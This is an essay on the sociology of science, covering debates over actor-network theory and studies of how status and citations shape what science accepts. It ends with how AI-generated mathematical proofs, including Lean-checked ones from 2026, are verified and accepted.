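In *Epistemological Chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) compared their fellow sociologists of science to people who dare one another to stay longest in front of oncoming traffic, because each new school had doubted more than the one before. Callon and Latour had gone furthest by doubting the distinction between people and things. According to *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, Collins had already taken Bloor's symmetry to mean that sociologists must treat the natural world as though it had no effect on how people perceive it.

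Collins and Yearley's main argument is that a sociologist can find out what fishermen want by spending time with them, but only a marine biologist has the expertise to report whether larvae attach to a collector. So when Callon gives the scallops a part in his story, he has to take the biologists' word for what they did, which sociologists had spent years learning not to do. Generalised symmetry was meant to be more radical than Bloor's version, but Collins and Yearley thought it gave authority back to the scientists. They made a similar complaint about an essay in which Latour described an automatic door closer as doing the work of a porter. They thought that, without its unusual vocabulary, the essay was an ordinary account of what a machine does.

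Callon and Latour replied in the same volume with *Don't Throw the Baby out with the Bath School!* (1992); Collins worked at the University of Bath. They understood the charge to be that they were bringing back naturalism and technical determinism, the beliefs that nature settles scientific disputes and that machines shape society by their own logic. They replied that Collins and Yearley could imagine only a line from nature to society, so that giving things any part looked like a surrender to scientists. Callon and Latour wanted to study how people settle what belongs to nature and what belongs to society, before either can serve as an explanation. They also pointed out that scientists disagree while a dispute is still open, so an observer can report what each side says about the scallops without endorsing any side.

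This reply works for the early part of the St Brieuc story, when other biologists could still have denied that the species anchored at all, but less well for the later years. Callon says the collectors stayed empty, which requires him to trust someone's count. That seems a small concession, since historians also rely on astronomers for the dates of eclipses without giving up their independence. Collins's rule creates a bigger problem, because a historian who treated the larvae as having no effect on the biologists could not easily explain why three people who badly wanted full collectors kept reporting empty ones.

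### Good arguments and strong armies

John Schuster, an Australian historian of science, agrees with much of Latour's *Science in Action*. Schuster (1989) accepts that a fact's status depends entirely on its later users. He also accepts that facts have no inertia, so a historian has to explain why a fact stays the same as well as why it changes. But he resists the picture of science that Latour builds on these observations. Latour describes science as a battlefield where, when two authors clash, the winner is whoever can muster the largest number of well-aligned and faithful allies on the spot.

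Olga Amsterdamska, in her 1990 review *Surely You Are Joking, Monsieur Latour!*, argued that counting allies cannot distinguish a good argument from a strong army, since both make an opponent give up. Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics in the Soviet Union makes this objection hard to dismiss. In 1948, with Stalin's approval, Lysenko had genetics banned, and many geneticists lost their posts. A Soviet biologist who disputed Lysenko's theory of heredity then risked more than the dissenter in the Professor's laboratory, who risked only wasting his time and annoying the Professor.

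Latour could answer in two ways. First, he could say that he never meant only to count allies. In an essay in *The Sociological Review*, Latour (1999) wanted to give up the word "network" because people had come to hear it as instant access to information, while he had meant a series of transformations in which each link changes what passes along it. The quality of the links would then matter as well as their number. Second, he could say that Lysenko's alliance was weaker than it looked, since it included the Soviet state but not the plants or the geneticists beyond the state's reach. Lysenko's hold on Soviet biology ended in the mid-1960s.

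Both answers depend on whether an ally would still support the claim if it were false, a distinction that Latour's word "force" tends to hide. The Professor's chromatograph would have drawn a second peak if his endorphin had been impure, but Stalin's officials would have dismissed the geneticists whether Lysenko was right or wrong. Both allies make it harder to disagree, but a biologist who gives way to the chromatograph learns something about the substance, while giving way to the officials teaches him only about the officials. So Amsterdamska is right that the number of allies is not enough for Latour's argument, unless he also asks whether each one would have abandoned the claim if it were false.

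### Pasteur's microbes

Simon Schaffer, a historian of science at Cambridge, reviewed *The Pasteurization of France* in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Bruno Latour* (1991). He accused Latour of hylozoism, the old doctrine that matter is alive, because Latour writes as though microbes had wills and took sides. His more damaging point is that Latour credits the microbes with behaviour that Pasteur's contemporaries still disputed. Koch and his colleagues in Berlin questioned the purity of Pasteur's cultures and the value of his anthrax vaccine. A historian who says that the bacillus came over to Pasteur's side has accepted Pasteur's version of events and left out some of the people who had reasons to reject it, a mistake that Latour's first rule of method was supposed to prevent.

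In principle, Latour can reply that a new object is at first only a list of test results, so a historian has no settled microbe to take for granted. In the opening chapter of *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) says that Pasteur makes his microbes while the microbes "make their Pasteur". Demeulenaere and Lallier find that many scholars who cite Latour's book on Pasteur as a founding work treat "microbes" as fixed essences, contrary to his approach. But Schaffer's criticism applies to the way Latour tells the story as well as to his theory. When the vaccine failed in Italy, Pasteur blamed people who had not followed his instructions, and Latour's account stays close to that explanation. A symmetrical account would have left open for longer whether the Italians or the vaccine had been at fault.

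### Bloor and the idle electron

Latour accused David Bloor's strong programme, whose symmetry rule he and Callon had extended, of explaining nature by society. Bloor replied in *Anti-Latour* (1999) that the programme explains people's beliefs about nature, not nature itself, and had always allowed that things affect what people see. He gave the example of Millikan, who measured the charge on the electron with tiny drops of oil, while Felix Ehrenhaft in Vienna reported charges smaller than Millikan's supposed minimum. Bloor argued that electrons were present in both laboratories, so they cannot explain why the two men disagreed. The explanation has to come from something that differed between them, such as their training or their expectations.

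Latour replied in the same journal, in *For David Bloor… and Beyond*, that things in Bloor's scheme exist but do nothing. If electrons make no difference to what physicists believe, admitting that they exist is only a courtesy. He had made the same point about Kant in *Pandora's Hope*, comparing things-in-themselves to dinner guests who announce "We are here, what you eat is not dust" and otherwise stay silent.

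Each man is right about a different comparison. Bloor compares two people who faced the same thing and disagreed, so the thing itself cannot explain why they disagreed. Guillemin and Brazeau changed their minds about what their brain extract did, but their training, careers and loyalties did not change between the first attempt and the third, so the explanation has to include the extract. Anyone asking whether support or evidence decided a dispute therefore has to say which cases they are comparing.

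### The people who bear the cost

The American sociologist Susan Leigh Star did not object to giving things a part in the story, but in an essay in *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), edited by Law, she asked from whose point of view it was told. Latour's Pasteur reminded her of a company executive who puts on a hard hat to tour the factory and talks statistics to the board. Other people, including secretaries, wives and laboratory technicians, do much of the work, and he gets the credit. Star writes that sociologists know how to describe translation from the scientist's point of view, but know much less about the technician's and less still about the janitor's. She reports a complaint that the order described by actor-network theory is "biased toward the point of view of the victors (or the management)".

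Callon's scallop paper fits the complaint. He follows the three researchers from the moment they return from Japan, calls them the prime movers of the story, and says that where they came from and why they act matter little at that point. The fishermen enter the story as the researchers define them. But Callon knew what this left out, and Star quotes his remark that "to speak for others is to first silence those in whose name we speak."

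Her main example is her allergy to onions. She once ordered a hamburger without onions at McDonald's and waited forty-five minutes while the staff quickly served everyone around her. Some months later, at another branch, her order took half an hour, and the friends she was with had finished eating by the time it came. The next time, she ordered the same as everyone else, took an extra plastic knife and scraped the onions off. If half the population were allergic, she says, restaurants would have found a way to deal with it. McDonald's added salad bars when there were enough dieters to matter. Because her allergy is rare, she has to do all the work of getting around the standard herself. The chain is stable and predictable for most customers, but to her it is "a source of chaos and trouble".

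UC Santa Cruz's *The State of Science and Justice* (2011), a report on a conference held in her honour, describes how her partner, Geoffrey Bowker, connected her method with her own life, which included long illness and severe pain. She followed marginalised and silenced people because their lives often show more clearly how work actually gets done.

Star's objection is partly moral, but it also affects how one measures success. In the sales figures, a customer who scrapes off the onions looks the same as one who likes them. An observer who counts enrolled allies from the recruiter's side will therefore overestimate how many people agree with the project, and may be surprised when some of them leave, as happened at St Brieuc. Still, Star grants that feminists who study the outsider and actor-network theorists who study the empire-builder both conclude that things might have been otherwise.

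### Latour's later position

By the 1990s many scientists believed that Latour denied reality. When a psychologist at a conference in Brazil asked him whether he believed in reality, he replied, "But of course!" She also asked whether we know more than we used to, and he said we know a thousand times more. He was less sure that science is cumulative, because the sciences also forget so much of their past, but on the whole he said it was.

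In the chapter of *Pandora's Hope* that tells this story, Latour says the question seemed strange to him because it makes sense only to a mind cut off from the world and hoping to become certain about it by looking. He blames Descartes for that picture and says philosophers have kept repairing it instead of giving it up. Laboratory workers are connected to things by their instruments and hands, so they can be relatively sure of a great deal without being absolutely certain. When Latour says there is no outside world, he means that he refuses to describe the world as cold, isolated and without a history.

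Latour also thinks a political fear lies behind the question. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates defends reason against Callicles, who thinks the strong should rule, and both despise the Athenian crowd. Latour argues that philosophers wanted a world untouched by human hands because it could overrule the mob. People with this fear take "science is social" to mean that truth is whatever the crowd decides. Latour made much the same point more bluntly to the journalist David Berreby, saying that a speed bump is a thing that will "break your damn car", not a sign. He accepted that a claim could be true, but said its truth does not explain how people made the claim.

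Latour did not withdraw the sentence about the "more right" structure, but *Pandora's Hope* is easier to reconcile with the causal version. The book adds that the more connected a science is to the rest of the world, the more accurate, verifiable and solid it becomes. Lysenko's biology was very well connected, including to the Politburo, so the claim needs some account of which connections have this effect.

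Latour soon had a political reason to worry about his earlier work. In an April 2003 lecture at Stanford, published as *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004), he discussed a memo by the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who advised his party to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour admitted that he had spent years trying to show the lack of certainty in the making of facts. He wrote that he had not meant to fool the public about a settled question, then added, "or did I?" *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?* (Sassower, 2022) quotes his complaint that American students were learning "that facts are made up" while extremists used the same argument "to destroy hard-won evidence that could save our lives".

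According to Antimatter's *The philosophy of Bruno Latour part II* (2011), many scientists and some historians took the essay as a recantation, though others read it differently. It is at least a warning that dissent can take few resources. In *Science in Action* the dissenter needs a better laboratory than his opponent's, but Luntz needed only the support of voters, who would never visit a laboratory. The essay also counts against the strongest reading of Latour, that facts consist of their support. On that reading, a successful campaign of doubt would have made global warming less of a fact, and Latour was plainly horrified by the idea that people might treat it that way.

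### What is left to test

Even the causal version has a problem with the word "ally". *Science in Action* calls the metal plates of the DNA model "a humble ally". If anything that behaves as a claim predicts is an ally of that claim, then by definition a claim gains an ally whenever it passes a test and loses one whenever it fails. One can always say afterwards that Blondlot lacked the rays and Schally the hormone, but had either man been right, the rays or the hormone would have counted as his ally. No outcome could then count against "success needs allies", although Latour wanted his principles to be open to refutation.

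Used this way, the word "ally" is still a helpful reminder to look at nets and metal plates as well as ministers. But it can't help a researcher decide whether to spend next month on another experiment or another grant committee.

The circle disappears if only people count as allies. It is then hard to dispute that people's support decides which evidence exists, since nobody could have measured the efficiency of Diesel's engine if MAN had not lent him a workshop. Whether support also affects how colleagues judge the evidence is more contested. Suppose two results rest on equally good evidence, but one has better-known authors or more friends among the reviewers. If support causes acceptance, colleagues should accept that result sooner or more widely. If scientists follow Merton's norms, the authors' fame and friends should make no difference.

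A claim's success attracts supporters, so counting them after it has won cannot show whether they helped it win. Wilkins liked the double helix after a minute's look, and he and Franklin then found that their X-ray data strongly supported it. Schally confirmed his rival's structure for somatostatin. In both cases, scientists became allies because of the evidence. Measuring what support adds requires varying the support while keeping the evidence the same.

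In a 1984 study of McDonald's that Star quotes, Law offered one explanation of what makes a recruiter good at enrolling allies. He wrote that the company divides its customers into classes, works out what each class is likely to want, and slightly diverts those wants towards its restaurants. He concluded that advertising and enrolment work "if the advertiser's theory of (practical) interests is workable". This could also be false, or true only in some trades. Szilard, for example, won his $2,000 with a joke that was not part of any plan.

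## Measurements of how far status and support decide what science accepts

An editor can test whether an author's status affects acceptance by sending the same manuscript to different reviewers under different names. Nobody can run that test on a past discovery such as the double helix.

### One manuscript under two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper co-written by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar. Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. Both worked at the same institute at Chapman University, so neither had the advantage of a more prestigious affiliation. Nobody had posted the paper online, so a reviewer could not have found out who wrote it by searching for its title.

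The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Of those who replied, 38.5 per cent accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

The main comparison covers 313 reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author. The manuscript they then opened showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

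| Recommendation | Inoua's name | No name | Smith's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 65% | 48% | 23% |
| Major revision | 25% | 28% | 19% |
| Minor revision | 8% | 22% | 38% |
| Accept | 2% | 2% | 21% |

These recommendations matter because in recent years the journal has published 93 per cent of the manuscripts that got past this stage. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks for how well its data supported its conclusions and for its figures and tables, though these were the same in every copy.

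Merton had predicted something like this in 1968, when he wrote that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel. The reviewers probably assumed that a paper by a famous economist was good. Huber and colleagues doubt that they were doing Smith a favour, since few of them are likely to have known him and he would never learn who had written which report. A long record of sound work is arguably evidence that a reviewer who can't check everything is right to use. That might excuse some extra trust in the conclusions, but hardly the higher marks for the figures.

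The penalty for being unknown is less certain than the bonus for being famous. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to read it judged it less harshly than those who found out afterwards. They were only a little harsher than reviewers who saw no author's name, and the difference could have been due to chance.

The study tested one paper in one field, with an unusually famous name on it. Smith, Inoua and the editor were also among the study's authors, though the team registered its plan in advance and assigned the versions at random. Nobody established how good the paper was, so we can't tell which reviewers judged it correctly. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 leading computer science conferences and reports that newcomers to a conference contribute a smaller share of its programme where reviewers can see authors' names. Its design is weaker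 because conferences choose their own rules and may differ in other ways.

### How citations built up a weak claim

Once a claim is in print, its author needs other researchers to cite it. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced how papers cited one another on the belief that, in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid and are damaged by it. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers that discussed this belief and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements.

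Ten of these papers contained most of the relevant experiments. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven had five or fewer affected fibres, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory that produced the four supporting papers. It had found the same molecules in regenerating muscle in every other disease it examined.

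Later papers cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94 per cent of those citations went to the four that supported the belief. Much of this imbalance came from four review articles by a single research group. Of all the chains of citations leading from paper to paper back through the literature, 95 per cent pass through one of those reviews. Some papers also cited unfavourable results as favourable. One laboratory had found nothing in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this as confirmation.

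The wording of claims also changed. An early paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later one cited it as stating that the deposits come before other damage. Latour and Woolgar had watched statements lose their qualifications in this way at the Salk Institute, but the scientists there were running instruments and had rivals looking for faults. Here the qualification disappeared through citation alone. Of the 37 citations given for this claim about timing, nine were to papers that did not address it. Any reader could have found this out in a library, which fits Latour's guess that hardly anyone checks.

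The belief also helped people get funding. Greenberg used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain nine successful grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found distorted citations in eight. One proposal cited the supposed early build-up of the protein as "justifying our focused investigation".

Greenberg doesn't conclude that all these authors were dishonest. Many may never have heard of the unfavourable papers, because no review article mentioned them, and it is hard to keep writing about a null result. Even an author who knows the contrary evidence can lose sight of it. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a published lecture, a psychologist recalls citing three twin studies in her talks on children's language disorders. For a year or two she left out a fourth that disagreed with them, although she knew it well and had worked with the people who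 wrote it.

Greenberg tested the effect of the neglect by building a version of the network in which every author who cited favourable evidence also cited the comparable unfavourable evidence. He ranked the papers by a method similar to the one search engines use for web pages. Five of the six neglected papers ranked among the authorities, alongside those that supported the belief.

He did no experiments on muscle, so he studied why people believed the claim, not whether it was true. He had to interpret each sentence, with a colleague checking 17 per cent of the papers, and he chose a claim from his own specialty. One network can't show how often this happens. Two later papers suggest that the problem extends beyond his disease. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (2024) describes inaccurate and distorted citations as common. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations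 in Biomedical Research* (2026) deals with authors who learn of a paper from a second one and cite only the first, which can pass on any misreading in the second.

### Who enters a field when its star dies

Greenberg's unfavourable papers had been written, but a powerful figure may also affect which papers anyone tries to write. Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for evidence of this in the deaths of 452 eminent American life scientists who were still doing research. Half of them were 61 or younger when they died.

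The economists took each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used software to find all the papers on closely related subjects. This gave them 3,076 small subfields. They compared how the numbers of papers and grants changed over time in these subfields and in about 31,000 others where similar stars were still alive.

After a star died, the star's co-authors published about 21 per cent less in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. Everyone else published about 9 per cent more, which made up for the loss after five years. The increase was largest among the most cited papers, at about 38 per cent for the top 1 per cent. It came mainly from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's old rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer ideas from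 elsewhere.

Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on an NIH funding panel and only three had edited a journal, so direct control over grants and journals probably doesn't explain why outsiders stayed away. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge someone so prominent. Outsiders moved in after the deaths of the more cited half of the stars, but for the less cited half the change was too small to distinguish from zero. A star's collaborators may matter too. Where more of them had sat on funding panels, the economists could detect no growth in outsiders' work. They treat these comparisons between groups of stars as correlations, since the stars and their subfields differed in other ways.

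If they are right, a star can discourage competing work without persuading anyone or even trying to. Latour's laboratory head, by contrast, gets his way by travelling and making promises. The star's effect still fits the causal version, because the star's standing affects what evidence other people produce.

The results only partly support Planck's remark. The newcomers mostly added to what the field believed rather than overturning it, and earlier researchers had found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so the dead star's subject gained papers that other subjects would otherwise have had. The results come from biomedicine, which has many small laboratories, and may not apply to particle physics, where a few large groups share the equipment.

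### The genes for depression

In the measurements so far, the people involved have had a large effect on which claims get attention. In psychiatric genetics, one claim had a great deal of support for two decades before it faced a much harder test.

In the 1990s it was expensive to read a person's DNA, so researchers interested in depression picked "candidate genes" they had some biological reason to suspect. The favourite was the gene for a protein that transports serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the early 2000s Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with a short version of one stretch of this gene. By 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a search in 2013 for papers on genes and depression returned more than 1,500 results, and researchers had tested almost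 200 genes, but few groups agreed with one another.

*Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* cites the test that did most to end this line of research, by Border and colleagues in 2019. They looked for links between the 18 most studied genes and depression among 621,214 people, defining depression in several ways, from a lifetime diagnosis to the severity of current symptoms. They also checked whether the genes mattered only for people who had suffered abuse, other trauma or poverty, as Caspi's group had proposed. They published their plan beforehand and set a lenient standard for a positive result, but found no clear effect. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes.

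The earlier studies had been far too small. The strongest variant found by searching the whole genome raises the odds of depression by about 4 per cent, and a study needs about 34,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it. Among 103 studies of how genes and environment combine, published between 2000 and 2009 on a range of psychiatric subjects, the median sample was 345 people. Yet 65 per cent of them reported a positive result. Ninety-six per cent of first reports were statistically significant, compared with 27 per cent of attempts to repeat a finding.

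The serotonin gene had many allies in Latour's sense, including laboratories, journals, a plausible biological story and thousands of citations. But most of them would have supported the claim even if it were false. A study of 345 people was too small to detect an effect of realistic size, and journals seldom published first reports that found no effect.

Defenders of candidate genes had objected that large studies measured depression crudely, ignored people's circumstances, and left out the repeated stretches of DNA that the original work had studied. Border's team included the repeats and the circumstances, and calculated that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain the result. Their subjects were of European ancestry and many had diagnosed themselves by questionnaire, so the team could not exclude a tiny effect, or an effect in some other population. But their results made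 the large effects reported earlier very hard to believe.

Some belief in candidate genes for depression has persisted. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* (2021) reports no link for any of the six in patients in north-western Pakistan, but still recommends studying them in more detail. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) reviews research on whether exercise helps people with some gene variants more than others. It calls the candidate-gene results biologically plausible, but a large and reliable effect from one common variant statistically unlikely.

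### What citations measure

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) tested whether much-cited papers are more likely to be right, which would let a newcomer judge a result by its citations and make the serotonin gene an exception. They used three large projects in which other researchers had repeated published experiments. According to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on their work, 39 per cent of the psychology results held up, along with 61 per cent of those from economics and 62 per cent of those from *Nature* and *Science*.

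Papers whose results failed to replicate had received on average 16 more citations a year than papers whose results did replicate, Times Higher Education reported. Among the 21 papers from *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was about 40 a year. The gap stayed the same after the failures became public, and only 12 per cent of the later citations mentioned the failures.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* adds that experts can predict quite well which results will hold up, so referees probably notice the weakness and let it pass. If so, the pattern is better evidence about top journals than about science as a whole. Suppose an editor accepts papers that are either very interesting or very solid. The interesting papers in that journal will tend to be less solid than the rest, even if interest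 and solidity are unrelated among all submitted papers.

Other studies have not always found the same pattern. Two groups that looked only at the psychology project found slightly more citations for the results that held up, though the difference could have been due to chance. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations in psychology do not predict which results will replicate. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* finds the opposite of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result. Computer models in systems biology that other people could reproduce got about 3.4 more citations than the rest from 2013 to 2020.

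Scientists do seem to take some notice of failed replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations with its own earlier trend. They estimate that a published failure reduced a paper's citations by about 14 per cent, and that the loss grew with time. They can't rule out other causes, such as changing fashions in research. A 14 per cent drop is small for a paper whose main result may be wrong, although one failed replication doesn't always prove that it is.

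Citations therefore measure uptake, meaning how far other people accept and use a result, and are a poor guide to its truth. This also weakens part of the evidence from the subfields whose star scientists died. The newcomers' papers drew more citations, so other scientists found them useful or interesting, but that alone does not show that they were more accurate.

### Early acceptance and later survival

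These measurements cover different stages in the reception of a claim. Smith's advantage appeared within a single round of review. Greenberg's citation network covered about fifteen years, during which nobody refuted the unfavourable papers, but most authors did not mention them. Research on candidate genes for depression was nearly thirty years old when Border's group published. For years, then, a claim's reception can depend heavily on who made it and who repeats it. A test whose result supporters could not influence ended the acceptance of the depression gene claims.

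That test needed supporters of its own. Most of Border's detailed data came from UK Biobank, which had persuaded about half a million people to visit 22 centres across Britain between 2006 and 2010 and give blood. Someone also had to develop a cheap way to read DNA. But the volunteers had signed up for medical research in general, not for a particular theory of depression, so their data could just as easily count against the serotonin gene as for it. Recruiting them affected when the answer came, but nobody could use them to choose the answer.

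Many prominent studies also lack such a test. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* started with 89 prominent medical studies and found that only 24 had a replication good enough to compare. Researchers know about only the false claims that somebody has tested. Other false claims may still be in use, with all their early supporters, and the number of known failures doesn't show how many there are.

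No one has yet randomly varied the support for a set of claims and then followed them until a rigorous test showed which were true. So we don't know how much longer a false claim survives because a famous person made it, or how many true claims disappear because no famous person made them. The evidence here is also limited to finance, psychology, computing and the life sciences, where a wrong result can go unnoticed for years. When Diesel's engines stopped, his licensees learned of the problems much sooner than that.

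## Which AI results still need people to accept them

How much a result depends on other people's agreement varies with the kind of result, and AI systems now produce most kinds.

| Result | Who has had to agree | What can stand in for them | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally checked proof | Specialists who read the proof | A program that checks every step | Judging whether the formal statement says what was meant |
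| Proof written for readers | Mathematicians who want to understand and reuse it | A formal check, but only for correctness | Grasping the idea and deciding whether it matters |
| Laboratory finding | Colleagues who trust the work or repeat it | Full records and repeated experiments, in part | Choosing what to test, and settling the credit |
| Medicine or machine in use | Regulators, buyers, patients and operators | Trials and performance figures, for whether it works | Permission, money and consent |

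### A proof as a message

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) described mathematics much as Latour would later describe biology. It criticized program verification, the attempt to prove by formal logic that software meets its specification. Advocates of verification wanted programs to be as certain as theorems, but the paper argued that theorems do not become certain through formal logic.

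In their account, a proof is a message. The mathematician first explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, and a wise one thinks again if they find it dull or doubtful. If they are convinced and interested, it goes to referees, and then to readers, who put it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own proofs. After enough of this, mathematicians treat the theorem as established, though almost nobody writes out the full logical deduction.

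Mathematicians sometimes accept a flawed proof or fail to find the error in one. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese team produced proofs of contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither team could find an error in the other's. A third team then got the same result as the Americans, and the Japanese team went back to think about it.

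De Millo and colleagues thought a program verification could never go through this process because nobody would read it, and "unless they can be read, understood, and refined, the verifications are worthless". They also thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport disagreed in a published *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on the letter, he credits the paper with excellent observations but complains that it set sensible engineering against a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held.

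Their forecast was about software, but if people can trust only what somebody has read, it should also hold for theorems. In 2026, AI systems produced several proofs that nobody could read in full.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for mathematics, in which a person or an AI can write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. Lean's core program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the proof. The reviewers who saw Vernon Smith's name were kinder to the paper, but whether the kernel accepts a proof does not depend on who wrote it. Lecture notes from MIT call this an unambiguous success criterion for AI, unlike the vague feedback of ordinary mathematical discussion. An AI can submit thousands of failed proofs to the kernel without using up anyone's patience or goodwill.

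On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method does fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. Researchers had based many other results on this hypothesis.

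OpenAI's algorithm takes about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, ignoring a much less important factor. Because $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the exponent eventually drops below $cn$ for any constant $c > 0$. According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of that paper's algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

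Two days after the announcements, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof but that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". He does not say which evidence convinced him. By then there was a Lean proof, a second company's paper, and simpler proofs that the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted for people to read. On De Millo's account, only the simpler proofs would be of much use.

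OpenAI also arranged for three human theorists, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, to verify and study the proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi were especially well qualified because they had proposed the hypothesis. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the three took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement.

The same day, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians had accepted for decades. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of turning a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists every one of them. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles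 by about 100 mathematicians. Accepting it has meant trusting other people's work, and Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats trust and consensus as part of its history.

Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were small, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most serious concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a way around the faulty argument.

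The specialists had been right that the theorem was true, but the proof they accepted contained an error. De Millo and colleagues had written that mathematicians' errors are corrected "not by formal symbolic logic, but by other mathematicians". Here a formal check found an error that other mathematicians had missed, although in drawing up its list of corrections Axiom consulted several of the experts whose work the classification rests on.

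Nobody is going to read 43.1 million lines, but people can still trust them if they trust the kernel, the one program that every Lean user relies on. That trust has limits, because Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. Its developers published an account of the bug in August 2026.

### What the formal statement means

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement it accompanies, but it can't check whether that statement is the one people had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to zero gives a counterexample. Lean accepts the two lines as a well-formed statement even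 though it is false.

People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. Other mistakes make a statement easier to prove. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* lists several, including the vacuous statement, whose conditions nothing can meet. For example, it is easy to prove that every even prime greater than two is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Google DeepMind similarly warns that although the kernel has checked the proofs in its *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers in Lean, people still have to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

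De Millo and colleagues also raised this objection. They argued that because people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, the step from one to the other must be informal. This argument has held up much better than their forecast about automatic verifiers. An AI can help compare a formal statement with what mathematicians meant, but because the meaning is theirs, the mathematicians make the final judgment on whether the two match.

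Even reading the statement can be hard. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's version of the classification says, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit no family. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the agents proved it. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

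Running the check can also take more computing power than the checker has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Like Latour's dissenter, he needed better equipment to go on doubting, and he got it from the company whose claim he was testing.

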